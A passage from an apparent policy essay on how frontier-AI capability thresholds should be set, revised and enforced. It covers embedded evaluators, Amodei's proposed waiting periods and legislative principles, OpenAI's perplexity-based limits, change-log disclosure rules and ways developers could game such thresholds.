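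McCandlish has said that METR's November report was separate from this arrangement, so its heavy redactions don't show how the new terms work. As of early December 2026, METR doesn't seem to have published an assessment under those terms. Evidence like that which Anthropic removed from the November report would be a good test of them, because an account of what is speeding up research doesn't obviously belong to any category the company can still redact. If Anthropic removed similar material from a report by the embedded team, METR could publicly object.

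Other companies had done less by mid-October. According to UA.News, OpenAI had promised a similar approach and, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, had signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. A promise of independent evaluation doesn't by itself give evaluators a desk inside the company or the right to publish.

Embedded evaluators could be particularly useful for checking rules about internal deployment. In a post on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same post, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, so outsiders may not know when such a model exists or when the 14 days begin. METR's team could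 check the dates against the company's internal records and report any breach without revealing how the model works.

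## Who should control changes to a threshold

Anthropic chose the length of its 14-day wait and can shorten it at any time. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei describes the company's recent voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Most capability thresholds have the same weakness, because the company that must follow the rule can also rewrite it. Governments could accept this, make developers disclose every change, or give someone else the final say on changes.

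### Leaving revision to developers

The main argument for leaving control with developers is that nobody yet knows where the thresholds belong. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI released the full version within the year, and it did no great harm. GPT-2 now looks primitive, as Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) points out. If a law had fixed a threshold at GPT-2's level, the mistake would have taken much longer to correct.

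Tests become outdated even faster. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, notes that models had largely saturated the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era by the time of GPT-4. If a law named a particular test, the test would soon be useless, but companies would still have to run it.

*Be It Enacted*, a draft federal law from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, would make frontier developers disclose how they evaluate and reduce risks, but would not regulate how they build models. People harmed by AI could sue under existing law, and states could not pass several kinds of AI law for three years while everyone learned more. Lawsuits work reasonably well for ordinary harms but are a poor defence against a catastrophe, because a court can act only afterwards and the company may be unable to pay damages.

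This option makes sense if developers revise their rules mainly because they are learning. It does not address conflicts of interest or competition, and companies have so far weakened their commitments about three times as often as they have strengthened them. Amodei has written that nobody should rely on big technology companies to regulate themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, uses that point to criticize Amodei, whose company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when he offered his first plan for slowing it down.

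### Making every change visible

California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice already regulate how developers revise their frameworks. Zhu proposes also requiring developers to list the changes.

| | California's law | EU code of practice | Zhu's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer provides | The modified framework and a justification | Regular assessments, and each update with a change log | A list of every material change and its direction |
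| Who receives it | The public | The EU's AI Office | Anyone who reads the developer's account |
| Deadline | 30 days after a material change | Five business days | The same as for the revised framework |

California's deadline for publishing a change runs from the date of the change, so outsiders get no warning. If the law had applied when Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company could have waited until about three weeks after the release to publish and justify the change.

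The EU's deadline is shorter, but the update goes to a regulator, and the public may see less. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of a fuller document it maintains under the EU code. A company could change the full document without changing the summary.

The Frontier Governance Framework also shows how a developer can follow the law while staying free to change its own rules. It has a section on managing changes, which covers how OpenAI approves updates and assesses the framework. But OpenAI commits to updating the document as its "processes and regulatory requirements change", so it can change its practices and then revise the rules that were supposed to constrain them. OpenAI also warns that the framework's tiers for loss of control, apart from those on AI self-improvement, "may evolve substantially", and that its approach to harmful manipulation may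 change too. These warnings are honest about immature science, but OpenAI can use them to justify almost any revision.

The highest cybersecurity tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework repeats the definition of Critical from its Preparedness Framework almost word for word. OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as the document that satisfies California's law. The company could therefore loosen the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide what happens to its models, and argue that the legal duty to justify changes didn't apply. Readers would have to compare the two documents to notice the difference.

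Zhu's proposal would make such comparisons easier because the company would have to list each change, rather than only give a justification, which can stay general. For example, when Google DeepMind rewrote its AI-research threshold, a proper entry would have shown each deletion and recorded that removing the word "can" made the threshold harder to reach.

The level of detail matters more than the format. Zhu found that the share of changes left unannounced was only eight percentage points lower with itemised change logs than with ordinary prose, a difference that could easily be chance with eight revisions. But companies that published more separate items left out fewer changes. Anthropic's marked-up copies come closest to meeting the proposed duty, although they show every edit without identifying which ones matter or whether they loosen the rules.

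A developer could satisfy such a duty in form while keeping readers in the dark:

- It could decide that an awkward change isn't material. California's law doesn't define a "material modification".
- It could combine twenty changes in one vague entry, or bury one serious change among hundreds of trivial edits.
- It could call a looser rule a "clarification".
- It could put the explanation where few people will look. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, Anthropic discussed the end of its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time its models reached ASL-3 in a linked PDF, but didn't flag it in the main version history.

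A law could prevent most of these tricks by defining a material change, requiring companies to show the old and new wording side by side, and covering every document they use to decide on releases. Zhu's definition of a material change would be a good start. Someone outside the company would still need to check how it labels each change, because some changes loosen a rule in one way and tighten it in another.

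Making threshold changes visible helps an honest developer show what it has learned. It also makes it harder for a developer to hide that it weakened a threshold for convenience, though it doesn't prevent this. It misses disputes over what unchanged wording means, as in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex. And it could make frameworks vaguer, since a company that promises less has less to report when it changes its mind.

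### Audits and waiting periods

Illinois will require audits from 2028. Auditors can find things that comparing texts would not reveal, such as whether staff tested the final version of a model or an earlier one. But if they judge a company only against its own framework, the company can weaken the framework before they arrive. Mowshowitz asks who would decide what a risk report must contain and whether it is good enough. He doubts that anyone could write a requirement that a determined company couldn't game.

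On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to society was unacceptable.
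3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has done with METR.
4. A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help to improve its successors. An agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

Under the fifth principle, a qualified agency would set the threshold instead of developers. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but according to Diario TI he doesn't propose specific threshold values. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and that complying with it wouldn't protect a careless company from lawsuits.

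A regulator with these powers could order the kind of halt that Anthropic removed from its policy in February 2026. Anthropic's support for such a law is consistent with its argument about competition, since the law would also bind its American rivals. But a company gives up little by supporting a law that may never pass. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Anthropic has nevertheless delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which is stronger evidence that it is willing to slow down.

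### What a waiting period would do

The waiting period is the most concrete of the five proposals, and its effect is easy to estimate. Suppose a new model would let researchers work *k* times as fast as they do with the old one. If they must wait *w* days to use it, and the next model takes longer than that to build, then:

delay to the next model = *w* × (1 − 1 ÷ *k*)

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
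|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule would therefore slow development only a little while AI helps slightly, and more as AI took over the work. If a model could design its successor almost instantly, a 14-day wait would still allow about 26 rounds of self-improvement a year, compared with four for a 90-day wait. Anthropic's shorter wait gives staff some time to study a new model, but only the longer one would slow development much.

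A waiting period is also easier to enforce than a capability threshold. An inspector could check dates and access records without deciding how dangerous a model is. But the law would still have to define which models are capable enough to trigger the wait, and a company could release a series of small improvements, each just below the trigger. Under Anthropic's version, the 14 days begin when training ends, so the rule would also need to cover unfinished copies of a model. Anthropic also exempts safety work, which can be hard to separate from other research because a better way of controlling a model may make it more useful.

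Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argues that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials, and that the rules would favour companies with many lawyers. Exempting smaller companies partly addresses that advantage, but it wouldn't help a newcomer that reached the frontier. Controlling the officials would require ordinary legal protections, such as published reasons for decisions and a right of appeal. An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, which is why Amodei pairs it with controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres.

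Others find the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would settle what happens after a model crosses the threshold, but someone would still have to set the threshold and test models against it.

### A limit that every developer shares

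OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei. The company's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had raised a similar possibility, an agreed yearly limit on the growth of AI capability. At the time, OpenAI also thought the world would eventually need an international authority with the power to inspect AI projects.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods improve. Before passing each threshold, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor their models' behaviour. OpenAI says that it paused training in September without knowing whether its rivals were following comparable standards. A shared limit would address this competition problem if everyone obeyed it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και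 δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens that actually appear:

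perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*)

Take the text "Paris is in France", and suppose that each word is one token.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| in | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| France | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| Average | | 1.151 |

The average, 1.151, is the log-perplexity, so the perplexity is exp(1.151), or about 3.16. The model was about as uncertain as if it had faced three equally likely choices at each step. Better predictions give a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that developers agreed not to go below.

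OpenAI (2026) published the log-perplexity of its models on its main test set, which is the company's internal code. The conversions to perplexity here assume natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
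| The next range | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | New abilities that nobody can yet name |

Pachocki argues that new abilities emerge mainly from better prediction, so perplexity should stay informative after today's benchmarks have become too easy. Perplexity can also be used whether people or AI systems did the research behind an improvement. He proposes that developers stop at an agreed limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. But he doesn't specify the first limit. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters' observation that he also doesn't define the milestone or say who would verify it.

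### Would perplexity work as a gate?

Perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose a second model splits "France" into two tokens but gives the whole sentence the same probability as before. The negative log-probabilities still add up to 4.605, but now we divide that total by five tokens instead of four. The second model's log-perplexity is therefore lower, at 0.92, and its perplexity falls to 2.5, even though it predicts the sentence no better.

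Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested fixing this by dividing by the number of bytes in the text. "Paris is in France" has 18 bytes, so both models would score 0.37 bits per byte. Microsoft has also shown that direct comparisons are possible. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, using the same tokens, and reported 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol.

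The choice of text is harder to standardise. A model trained on a lot of code will do well on OpenAI's test set, and one trained mainly on scientific papers may do badly even if it is better at biology. Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers point out that a model with a low perplexity score isn't necessarily accurate.

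A more serious problem is that perplexity doesn't measure improvements made after a model has learned to predict text. Pachocki admits that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In that period, OpenAI introduced its reasoning models and rated GPT-5 High for biological risk. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed that change.

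Outsiders can't verify the published figures, because OpenAI calculated them on private code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve partly reflects how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it's possible, since OpenAI used little test data.

Developers have so far wanted the lowest perplexity they could get. If release decisions depended on a perplexity limit, they would have reasons to keep the score above it. A company could stop the first stage of training just above the limit and put its computing power into reasoning and reinforcement learning instead. It could also leave text like the test's out of the training data, or switch to longer tokens, which would raise the score per token. Some of these choices might also be sensible engineering, so an inspector couldn't easily prove that a company was evading the limit.

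Even an honest score would be hard to turn into a series of limits. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it were 0.60, moving from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the error that can still be removed. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove 13%. Pachocki expects small gains near the lowest possible score to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so evenly spaced thresholds could allow larger and larger jumps in danger.

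Perplexity is more useful for deciding when to inspect a model closely than for deciding whether it is safe. It can indicate that a model is likely to have new abilities before anyone knows which tests to run. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, supports basing limits on it and wants other companies to publish their scores. Mowshowitz thinks a record of each company's progress would be useful even before anyone can compare companies. He also points out that Anthropic prefers tests of capability but hasn't named a specific measure.

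### Protecting the measure

Developers will have an incentive to game the test behind a threshold, whoever sets it. An outside body could reduce this risk by keeping the test set secret. If the test measures perplexity, the body could collect new text after a model has finished training, so that the developer couldn't prepare for it. It could run the test inside the company, so that the model weights wouldn't have to leave. It would also need to run older models on the new text to tell whether a change in score came from the model or the text.

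Using several indicators is safer than using one only if the rule for combining them is sensible. Suppose three independent tests each detect a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 10% of the time.

| Rule for stopping a release | Dangerous model gets through | Harmless model gets stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test raises an alarm | 0.8% | 27% |
| At least two do | 10% | 3% |
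| All three do | 49% | 0.1% |

For catastrophic risks, the first rule is usually best, followed by further testing to clear the harmless models it flags. A developer that required all three alarms before stopping a release could say it uses several tests while letting through almost half of the dangerous models. Real tests also share weaknesses, so the first rule would miss more dangerous models than the table shows.

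A safety margin protects against errors in measurement. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" in its Frontier Governance Framework but doesn't say how large they should be. One clear rule would be to treat a threshold as crossed once the upper end of an estimate's 95% range reaches it. Under this rule, METR's October 2026 estimate would have put Anthropic over its AI-research threshold of 2, because the range extended well past that number. The rule would also give developers a reason to measure more precisely, because a narrower range would be less likely to reach the threshold.

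The most useful protection against convenient revisions is to let developers tighten a rule immediately but require them to announce any loosening well in advance. This would give critics the time to respond that Greenblatt wants. If Anthropic had given 60 days' notice of its narrower security standard, the change would have taken effect on 13 July 2025. The company would have had to meet the old standard for Claude Opus 4 or delay the model by 52 days.

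That delay illustrates the strongest argument for keeping rules easy to change. If the old standard was unrealistic, customers would have waited seven weeks for no safety benefit. Strict procedures could also discourage companies from adopting ambitious rules. To fix urgent mistakes, an outside body could approve a change faster when the developer showed evidence that the old rule was wrong. The law would also need to set minimum requirements so that companies couldn't avoid the procedure by promising almost nothing.

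Such a body wouldn't have to write the thresholds itself, and its workload would be manageable. Zhu counts fewer than twenty revisions since 2023, and those examined in detail loosened an average of about nineteen commitments each. The body would also need the power to settle disputes about what a rule means. Otherwise, a developer that couldn't get permission to loosen a threshold could interpret it more generously instead.
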